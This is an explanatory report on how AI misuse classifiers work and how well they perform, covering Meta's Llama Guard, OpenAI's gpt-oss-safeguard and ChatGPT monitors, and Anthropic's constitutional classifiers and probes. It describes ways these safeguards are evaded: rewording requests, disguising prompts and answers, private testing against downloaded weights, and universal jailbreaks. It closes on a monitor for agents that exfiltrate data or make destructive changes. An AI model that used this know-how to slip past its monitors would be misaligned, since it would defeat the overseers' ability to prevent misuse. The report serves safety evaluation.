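### How often it is wrong

At a threshold of 0.5, the 2023 model flagged 86% of the harmful prompts in Meta's test set, and 88% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Just under half of the prompts in the full dataset were harmful, so these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 11%. The test favoured the model because the same red team labelled the training and test examples under the same rules.

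For later versions, Meta often gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number:

*F1* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* reports that Llama Guard 3 performed better than Llama Guard 2 on an internal test, with a much lower false-positive rate. On XSTest, a public set that includes harmless prompts that look harmful, the two versions had the same F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. Llama Guard 3 again had fewer false positives, so if the scores were exactly equal, it must also have caught fewer of the harmful prompts.

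An average score can also hide large differences between categories. In Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, F1 scores for judging answers range from 0.995 on indiscriminate weapons to 0.698 on child exploitation. The model did worse at judging prompts than at judging answers, with lower recall and more false positives, which Meta attributes to ambiguity.

Anyone can download the weights, so researchers can run their own tests, and some of the results are less favorable. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models on six existing multilingual benchmarks. Llama Guard 4 averaged an F1 score of 0.55, below the 0.60 of the older Llama Guard 3 8B. The newer version also scored slightly lower in *RealGuard* (2026), on both requests and answers, so a developer who checks only text may have little reason to upgrade.

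Zhao and colleagues also built a harder test from AI regulations in 13 jurisdictions. Llama Guard 4 flagged 30% of the plainly worded harmful requests and 4% of the harmless ones. When the team reworded the requests to sound like professional or bureaucratic enquiries, it flagged only 16% of the harmful ones. On answers, it flagged 3% of the harmful ones and 13% of the harmless ones, which is worse than flagging at random. Some of the rules concern duties that Meta's 14 categories don't mention, so part of this failure comes from the list rather than from how the model applies it. The test's labels are also imperfect, since five language models produced them and human annotators agreed with them 82% of the time.

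### A guard model that reasons first

Llama Guard receives the policy as input but gives its verdict immediately. In October 2025, OpenAI released two downloadable models that reason before they give a verdict. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that a developer supplies a written policy and the content to check, and the model works out how the policy applies to that content. The policy needn't concern safety. A gaming forum could write one on posts about cheating. The developer can read the reasoning and revise the policy where the model misapplied it, though the reasoning may also include rules that aren't in the policy.

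OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models applied several policies at once. The larger model got every policy right for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built on. This is a strict test, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

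In the regulation test, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 94% of the plainly worded harmful requests and 72% of the reworded ones. It also flagged 27% of the harmless plainly worded requests, but almost none of the harmless reworded ones. The comparison with Llama Guard isn't fair, because Zhao and colleagues gave the relevant rule to gpt-oss-safeguard but not to Llama Guard. When they tested an early version of their own guard model on rules it hadn't trained on, supplying the rule raised its average F1 score from 0.61 to 0.75.

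The main drawback of reasoning is that it takes time. Llama Guard's verdict is about three tokens long, while gpt-oss-safeguard has to write out its reasoning first. On the same processor, Zhao and colleagues measured an average of 0.28 seconds per check for Llama Guard 4 and 13.3 seconds, nearly 50 times as long, for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. Better-optimised software could shorten both times, and *RealGuard* reports only 0.06 seconds for Llama Guard 4. But few users would wait 13 seconds for an answer to begin. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard needs to check, and sometimes runs that slower check in the background.

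### From the download to a product

Unlike a hosted classifier, a downloaded copy of Llama Guard stays the same, so other researchers can repeat a test exactly. Attackers can also download a copy and try different wordings in private until it writes "safe". They can also try to instruct the guard directly, because the conversation sits in the same prompt as the guard's task instructions. Inan and colleagues acknowledged that such attempts might alter or bypass the check.

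None of these tests can show whether a particular chat product uses Llama Guard. Even if the company confirmed it, an outsider would need the product's category list and threshold to predict what it blocks.

The publication of Llama Guard 4 is weak evidence about what protects Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, because Meta designed the classifier to work with its Llama 4 models and the assistant runs on Muse Spark. An older guide, Meta's *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, lists classifiers that detect unsafe inputs or outputs among the steps in building its AI features. In 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* described "a multi-layered set of mitigations" for Muse Spark. Before those safeguards, Meta had judged that the model's chemical and biological capabilities were likely to reach its "high risk" category. Meta kept the same mitigations for a later version, according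 to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*. These descriptions would fit many other classifiers as well as they fit Llama Guard.

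## How do Anthropic's constitutional classifiers work?

Anthropic uses its constitution to generate the classifier's training data, so the finished classifier doesn't need the full rules as input. Llama Guard, by contrast, is given its list of harm categories with every message it checks.

The classifiers also have a much narrower purpose than Llama Guard or OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Sharma and colleagues built the first ones to stop universal jailbreaks that extract information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that a jailbreak that works on only one question is of little use to a person without scientific training, who needs many correct answers to make such a weapon and can't tell which answers are wrong.

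Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps that must all succeed. With help from an unguarded model, each step has a 95% chance of success, so the whole process has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance. For the guarded model, they assumed detailed answers to 60% of the questions, the best result of any tester, and half-detailed answers, with a 50% chance of success, for the rest. The chance per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing all 50 falls to about two in a million. They acknowledge that real attackers could ask follow-up questions to recover from a mistake, so this number is only illustrative. But the calculation shows why they worry less about an attack that works on a few questions than about one that works on all of them.

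### From rules to training data

The constitution that Sharma and colleagues published covers chemical weapons. Its harmful side lists the acquisition, production, formulation and weaponisation of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention, along with ways around export controls and suppliers' checks. The harmless side is much longer:

| Part of the harmless constitution | Examples |
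|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | Common medications and their uses, the chemistry of fireworks, laboratory safety |
| Harmful, but not chemistry | Making a fake ID, hacking into a hospital, building a gun |
| Harmless, and not chemistry | Gardening advice, making a sandwich |

The middle row limits the classifier to its subject. If someone asks how to make a fake ID, this classifier should let the request through and leave Claude to refuse it. The nurse's question about a fatal dose of a common painkiller would probably pass too, since common painkillers aren't on Schedule 1.

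A helpful-only model, which developers train to help with anything, then writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to each request. The model still sometimes refuses, so another model finds the refusals and the team discards them. Otherwise, the classifier might learn to treat refusals as harmful content.

The team then varies the examples by translating them into other languages, paraphrasing them, changing the developer's standing instructions, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several of these changes. Each example keeps its label, so the classifier has to learn that a forbidden request is still forbidden in French or inside a role-play. In tests, larger classifiers were generally more robust, as were those trained on more data and more kinds of variation.

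For an early prototype, Sharma and colleagues also had a model invent new attacks as extra data. They left this data out of a later version because the supposedly harmless examples that came with it were too close to the forbidden topics.

The harmless examples come from the harmless constitution and from a fixed pool of ordinary requests that Anthropic got from a contractor. Including the examples from the harmless constitution improved robustness by more than 40%. Harmless examples help because a classifier that can tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry can use a lower threshold, and so catch more attacks, without flagging more homework questions. Developers can also look at what a classifier wrongly flags, add harmless examples on those subjects and retrain it.

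Others have adopted the method. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a downloadable classifier whose constitution has 46 files, 29 on harmful content and 17 on harmless content, divided into 2,940 subcategories. The file on violence has a rule excluding figurative language, so that saying a comedian "killed" last night doesn't trigger a flag, but the file on weapons of mass destruction has no such rule.

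### Scoring the answer as it streams

Sharma and colleagues made the first version's input and output classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. They started from the base model, before Anthropic had trained it to refuse anything. Refusal training teaches a model a standard of harm that can differ from the constitution's. For example, the model may treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, whereas this constitution covers only chemical weapons.

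The input classifier works much like Llama Guard. It receives a template containing the conversation, a question about whether the conversation is harmful, and a reply that stops mid-sentence, and it predicts how the sentence continues. The template also includes an instruction to flag any attempt to set up a code or cipher, whatever the content, because an output classifier may not be able to read the coded answer.

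The output classifier has to give a score at every token, so it uses a value head, a small added unit that converts the model's internal state into a number. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, the value head was less accurate than predicting the next word, but it made streaming simpler.

Training it raises a difficulty, because each label applies to a whole answer and the classifier has to judge an unfinished one. One option is to compare the score at every token with the label. This makes training stable but doesn't match how the classifier will work in use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer for good. The other option is to compare the highest score so far, which matches the real use but gives the classifier only one token at a time to learn from. Sharma and colleagues moved gradually from the first to the second:

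*p*ₜ = (1 − *ω*) × *s*ₜ + *ω* × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the value head's score at token *t*, *p*ₜ is the prediction that training compares with the label, and *ω* is a weight that rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. If the first three scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the prediction at the third token is 0.2 when training begins, 0.45 when *ω* reaches 0.5, and 0.7 at the end.

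A classifier needs to catch a harmful answer before the user reads the harmful part. To test this, Sharma and colleagues cut off each blocked answer at the token where the classifier's score first passed the threshold, and had a language model judge the part that the user would have seen. That part was already harmful in 117 of 10,000 jailbreak attempts.

### What the first version achieved

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with a constitution that covered all four kinds of weapon. They offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype blocked about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made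 it impractical for a real product.

The later version, with the chemical constitution, was far more practical. It cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it guarded.

On a sample of prompts from the human testers, a helpful-only model gave harmful answers 16% of the time. Refusal training reduced that only to 14%, while an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier to 0.5%. The comparison puts refusal training at a disadvantage because the testers wrote these prompts to get past a guarded version of Claude, and many softened their questions so much that even an unguarded model gave little harmful detail.

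#### Is 0.38% a rate or an increase?

The best-known number from the first paper measures needless blocks, and later texts describe it differently. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as a 0.38% increase in refusal rates, while Cunningham and colleagues describe it as a refusal rate of 0.38%.

In the original paper, Sharma and colleagues call the increase in refusals absolute, meaning that the refusal rate rose 0.38 percentage points above Claude's own. They measured it on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, where 0.38 points comes to 19 conversations. A relative increase of 0.38% would have been too small to measure. If Claude alone had refused 100 of those conversations, a relative increase of that size would have added less than half a conversation.

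Anthropic says the 0.38-percentage-point increase wasn't statistically significant in a sample of this size. The sample was of all traffic, so the increase is in the flag rate, not strictly in the false-positive rate.

The number also applies only to the chemical constitution. The improved classifiers flagged about 1.74% of traffic when they used the prototype's broader constitution. Chemists also fared much worse than the average user. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues think a lack of chemical understanding explains most of them.

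#### The public demo

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack the system for a week. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but then four participants did. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that was borderline universal. Anthropic counted 339 serious participants and about 3,700 hours of effort.

The demo was easier to attack than a real product in two respects. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in a real product it could have updated them when it found a weakness. Still, participants broke the usable version in less than a week, and the prototype that withstood more hours of testing had blocked nearly half of all traffic.

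### Reading the answer together with its prompt

In further testing, attackers got past the first design by disguising requests and answers, because each classifier read only half of the conversation. But when Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with questions from GPQA, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who depends on the answers would therefore get many wrong ones, though the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

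Cunningham and colleagues' remedy is the exchange classifier, which checks the prompt before the main model starts writing, and then the answer in small batches of tokens. They didn't need to train it specially, because their existing input classifier worked well when they gave it the answer too. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, because a model the size of Claude Haiku now read the answers instead of a smaller one.

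The researchers compared the systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in the older system over 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to develop. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

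### How a cascade saves money

Nearly all conversations are harmless, so running a compute-intensive classifier on every one wastes most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore screen traffic first with a classifier that uses less compute, and only about 10% goes on to the more intensive one.

The first classifier costs about a third as much per conversation as the second. If the second costs 1 unit per conversation, the average cost of a conversation is:

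1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of that, or 77%. The more compute-intensive second stage, which makes all the final decisions, accounts for the other 23%. Once a cascade works this well, making the second stage more efficient gains little, because even eliminating its compute would reduce the total by only 23%.

By the same arithmetic, the cascade uses 2.3 times less compute than running the second classifier on everything. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger saving, a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, but most of it came from their new second-stage classifier. That classifier is made from Claude Haiku 4.5, runs on better-optimised software and needs a third of the compute of the old one. This leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, which is lower than 2.3 presumably because the third and the tenth used in the arithmetic are rounded.

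### The linear probe

To reduce the compute further, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which needs almost no extra compute. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the main model's activations as input instead of the text. Activations are internal numbers. The main model already computes thousands of them for every token as it writes, and normally discards them.

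Anthropic had tried this in 2025. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. The probe in the 2026 system calculates:

*p*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵀ*ψ*ₜ + *b*)

- *t* is the position of the current token in the conversation.
- *ψ*ₜ (psi) is the list of activations at that token, taken from all the main model's layers and joined end to end.
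- *W* is a list of weights, one for each activation, which the probe learns in training. *W*ᵀ*ψ*ₜ means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.
- *b* is a constant, also learned, that shifts the total up or down.
- σ (sigma) is the function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- *p*ₜ is the resulting estimate that the exchange is harmful.

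The total inside the brackets is the logit, *z*ₜ. A logit of 0 gives an estimate of 0.5, a positive logit gives a higher estimate, and a negative logit gives a lower one.

A probe takes very little computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would take about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate language model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

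#### Averaging over a window

A single token can produce a high logit for no good reason, and in a long answer this is almost bound to happen somewhere. In training, the probe therefore averages its logits over the last *M* tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / *M*

The bar over the *z* marks the average, and *M* is the length of the window. Cunningham and colleagues got the best results with *M* at about 16. Suppose that fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and the sixteenth has one of +12. By itself, the last token would give an estimate above 0.9999, and the system would act on it. The average is (15 × −4 + 12) / 16 = −3, which gives an estimate of 0.05. If all sixteen tokens had a moderate logit of +2, the average would be 2 and the estimate 0.88. With averaging, steady evidence can therefore raise the estimate more than a single spike does. If the window is too long, a short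 harmful passage barely changes the average, and very long windows did worse in their tests.

In the live system, the probe uses a moving average, which mixes each new logit into the previous average. This behaves similarly to averaging the last sixteen logits, but the system only has to store one number instead of sixteen.

#### Learning from whole conversations

The probe has the same difficulty with labels as the output classifier. If two conversations open with the same question about solvents and only one goes on to nerve agents, ordinary training would label the question harmful in one and harmless in the other. The probe would then learn to score the question 0.5, even though it is innocent.

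Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by weighting each position in training in proportion to e raised to the power *z̄*ₜ/*τ*, where *τ* (tau) is a setting that they left at 1. A position with an average logit of +2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with −4. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for treating the innocent opening as innocent, whatever follows, but heavily penalizes it for a confident alarm in a harmless conversation. The heavy penalty is appropriate because, in use, one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

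The probe alone missed about 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 attempts from human testers. It missed fewer than the small first-stage classifier and slightly more than the one made from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions, which is one reason not to let it block anything without a second check.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two ordinary classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other. Anthropic also says that attackers find a model's internal activations harder to manipulate than its final output. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) cites similar work by other companies, including work on activation classifiers from OpenAI and the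 research company Goodfire, and on probes for Google's Gemini.

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. The decision then rests on both:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or an estimate of 0.44. Depending on the threshold, the classifier's low score might keep the answer from being blocked.

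The first stage now uses almost no compute, so the same calculation as before gives an average of about 0.055 units instead of 0.433, which is 7.9 times less. Cunningham and colleagues report a reduction of roughly 8 times. Anthropic estimates that the whole system uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

### The four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues, who presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, compare four systems:

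| System | Compute (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 test queries | Flag rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe with exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

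The reduction in compute is large and hardly in doubt. The differences in robustness are less certain because testers found very few vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the older pair, testers would have expected to find about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, but they would still have found two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The evidence that the probe system is more robust than the cascade is even weaker. At the cascade's rate, testers would have expected to find 1.7 vulnerabilities in the probe system, and they found one.

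Together, though, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older system's rate. That is decent evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps. It isn't a clean experiment, since Cunningham and colleagues changed four of the eight questions, raised the rewards, and began showing testers sample questions with the marking criteria partway through. Those changes probably helped the people attacking the last two systems, so they are unlikely to explain the improvement.

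The first row is a new version of the 2025 paper's system, which Cunningham and colleagues built on the same design. From that version to the final system, the flag rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third, and the two systems in between had lower rates than the final one. Anthropic's summary gives the drop as 87% because it compares the final rate with the 0.38% from the first paper, which was measured with a different constitution, different thresholds and an older model. The summary also describes the 0.05% as a rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues report it as the share of all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the classifiers flagged during a month-long trial in December 2025, and some of those flags may have been correct.

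A rate of 0.05% is one conversation in 2,000, which few users would notice. The figure is for classifiers with a narrow constitution and doesn't apply to the much broader ones that Anthropic later put on Claude Fable 5.

### What 1,700 hours of testing can show

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system, with up to $35,000 in rewards available. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, even when the answers only had to contain half the detail an unguarded model would give.

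This shows that the system takes a lot of work to break for people of that kind, working in that way, but it doesn't set a firm limit on what attackers could do. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at a steady rate, finding none in 1,736 hours would still be compatible with about one every 580 hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. Fifteen people working full time would put in 580 hours in about a week.

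More importantly, other attackers may not resemble the testers. In the bounty programme, no single jailbreak got the two-stage cascade to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the American and British government institutes for AI testing also found universal jailbreaks in earlier versions of the classifiers, which Anthropic used to improve its defences. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the new system. In February, UK AISI announced a fully automated method for developing universal jailbreaks, and said it believed this was the first automated attack to succeed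 against constitutional classifiers. Automation makes any estimate of the hours needed to find a jailbreak less meaningful, because a computer can make attempts all night and most of the human effort goes into devising the method.

#### When the classifier isn't running

The number of hours spent testing is also weak evidence that the classifier is properly connected to the product. During the first bounty programme, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error. After the output classifier flagged an answer, the system could still send the user up to 128 more tokens of it.

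A much larger failure became public in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes it, drawing on Anthropic's own risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record-keeping, so nobody reviewed the chats at the time.

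Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the messages, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Even skilled red-teaming of the public system would not have uncovered this, because the classifiers were on there.

#### A check after the answer

A classifier that acts in real time on every conversation must be fast and use little compute. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used a slower check. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation just after it responds. Following a short added instruction, Claude gives the type of harm (if any), a priority for human review, and a one-sentence explanation. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment takes only a few extra tokens.

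The assessment comes too late to block the answer, but it can reveal misuse that the blocking classifiers missed, and Anthropic has used it to improve them. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Those percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so attacks that both miss don't lower them.

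## How does OpenAI screen conversations in ChatGPT as they happen?

OpenAI also checks conversations in stages while the model is answering. Like Anthropic, it concentrates on a few subjects. Its live system looks for dangerous help with biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and blocks answers itself. The moderation endpoint that OpenAI offers to developers is a separate system that only returns scores, so developers can't use those scores to predict what ChatGPT will block.

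The live safeguards depend on how OpenAI rates a model under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, which activated the associated safeguards, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed its first model treated as High in cybersecurity.

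OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes the system most fully. It covers Sol, the most capable model; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treats all three as High in both areas.

### A topic check, then a judgement

OpenAI relies mainly on a two-tier monitor that scans messages in all conversations. The first tier is a fast classifier that detects whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the content goes to the second tier, a guard model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The reasoner determines which category of OpenAI's threat taxonomy the answer falls into, if any, and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk.

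A student who asks how vaccines work would probably trigger the topic classifier, because the question is about biology. The reasoner should then allow the answer. An attacker who hides a bad purpose behind an innocent story still has to mention the biology, so the topic can be easier to detect than the intent. Screening by topic first means the reasoner has to check many harmless conversations about biology, but it can skip unrelated ones, such as requests for recipes or cover letters.

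OpenAI makes the monitor stricter than the main model to restrict some dual-use help that the model's training allows. In biology, this includes troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or improving a method for growing a toxin. In cybersecurity, it includes large-scale searches for vulnerabilities and exploits that chain several flaws. GPT-5.6 may therefore start writing an answer that the monitor then blocks.

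OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

### What the recall figures mean

OpenAI measured the GPT-5.6 monitor on a set of difficult examples. Some were borderline cases from real traffic, some came from the company's investigations team, and others were synthetic. The recall figures are for both tiers working together:

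| | Overall | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

Because the tiers work in series, a harmful message has to be flagged twice before the system blocks anything. Suppose the topic classifier flags 95% of harmful cybersecurity messages, and the reasoner flags 85% of those it receives. Both numbers are invented. The combined recall is:

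0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81

That is very close to the published 80.6%, but recalls of 85% for the topic classifier and 95% for the reasoner would give about the same result, so the published figure isn't enough to tell which tier is weaker. Neither tier can have a recall below 80.6% on this test, though, because the two together can't catch more than either one does alone.

The overall figures are higher than those for prompts and answers, which is consistent with OpenAI counting an example as caught when either check flagged it. If so, checking the prompt as well as the answer raises recall by 5.1 points in biology but only 0.8 points in cybersecurity. If the two cybersecurity checks missed examples independently, together they would catch about 95%. They must therefore mostly miss the same examples, presumably because a task that looks like ordinary debugging in the prompt also looks that way in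 the answer.

The 19.4% miss rate on harmful cybersecurity examples is probably higher than it would be on cruder requests, because OpenAI chose difficult examples. OpenAI also expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each harmful exchange had an independent 19.4% chance of being missed, five in a row would all be missed only about once in 3,600 attempts. But the chances aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a way to disguise a harmful request can use it again. This is why OpenAI worries much more about universal jailbreaks than about ones that work on a single task.

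OpenAI is also preparing for models that could help experts create new biological threats. It gave red-teamers six tasks that stand in for this kind of work, and in early results the safeguards flagged 93.5% of the red-teamers' key prompts.

### Reading activations while the answer streams

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers. Like Anthropic's linear probe, they read the main model's internal activations instead of its text. If the activations suggest the model may be about to produce something harmful, the system stops showing new text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, the text resumes.

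Anthropic's first output classifier could only stop an answer permanently. OpenAI can pause an answer instead, so a false alarm delays the answer rather than ending it. This lets OpenAI use a more sensitive classifier. The delay could still annoy users, particularly if a reasoning model does the checking.

OpenAI uses this pausing system for higher-risk cases. Its first tier detects topics with both activation-based classifiers and an updated version of the older topic classifiers. If any of them flags content, that content goes to the reasoner. This raises the first tier's recall, but it can't stop a harmful answer that the reasoner wrongly approves.

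Only Sol and Terra have activation classifiers. Luna has the two-tier monitor with the older kind of topic classifier. Activation patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each one. A classifier that reads text, such as Llama Guard, can often work with a new model with little change.

### "Ten times more" blocking

OpenAI wrote that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol "block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those for previous models. The statement gives no unit, so "activity" could refer to messages, conversations or accounts. "Potentially harmful" also covers a lot of legitimate security work.

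The tenfold increase probably came more from sending more content to the reasoner, blocking more kinds of dual-use work, or both, than from getting better at recognising attacks. Recall can't exceed 100%, so it could have risen tenfold only if the earlier safeguards had caught a tenth of the harmful activity or less. OpenAI also found that the reasoner performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5 in offline tests. A more capable model may also have attracted more people trying to misuse it.

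OpenAI called this approach conservative, acknowledged that it could create friction for harmless users, and said it would keep reducing the impact on them. In the meantime, users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can retry a prompt on a less capable model. The reasoning is the same as for Anthropic's fallback, because a weaker model can do less damage with the same request. On Fable the switch is normally automatic, whereas OpenAI describes its version as optional.

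### How the safeguards hold up under attack

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, safeguards on | 10.0% |
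| With the jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced Sol's ability, so an attacker who got it past the safeguards could have used nearly all of that ability. The safeguards stopped most of the attack even before the fixes. The 0% is less informative because it comes from the same attack that OpenAI was trying to stop.

UK AISI had more success with new attacks. In every round of testing that OpenAI had reported by the launch, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability. The testers had advantages that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy, the reasoner's chain of thought (its written reasoning), and immediate feedback on what the classifiers flagged. OpenAI worked to reproduce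 and fix each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

These findings give reason to doubt the 80.6% figure as a measure of security. Recall on a fixed set of examples is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch someone who can keep changing the wording until it is no longer flagged.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

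OpenAI kept the two-tier monitor and the activation classifiers, and put much of its new effort into Astra's own refusals. When attackers used jailbreaks to ask for cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time without any classifiers, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a stricter boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it considers higher-risk because of their earlier activity. With that boundary on, Astra refuses most dual-use cybersecurity requests that it would accept from other accounts, and the monitors take in more context.

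OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an outside test of the safeguards by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The test mixes requests that SecureBio thinks a system should turn away with harmless ones:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra's system let through about half as many of the harmful requests, but it stopped 4.7% of the harmless ones instead of 1%. The test counts blocks and evasive answers together, so the results can't be used to separate the classifiers' contribution from the model's. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is well below the 94.8% recall OpenAI measured for its biology monitor. The two tests use different requests and count different things, but the gap is a good reason not to treat either number as the system's general recall.

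#### A monitor for the model's own conduct

Astra also has a monitor for misconduct by the model. It reads the conversation and the agent's chain of thought and actions to check whether the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes that nobody asked for.

This misalignment monitor runs while the agent works, so an action can take effect before the monitor intervenes. If the monitor finds a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review what happened and let the agent continue, but in the API the task stops.

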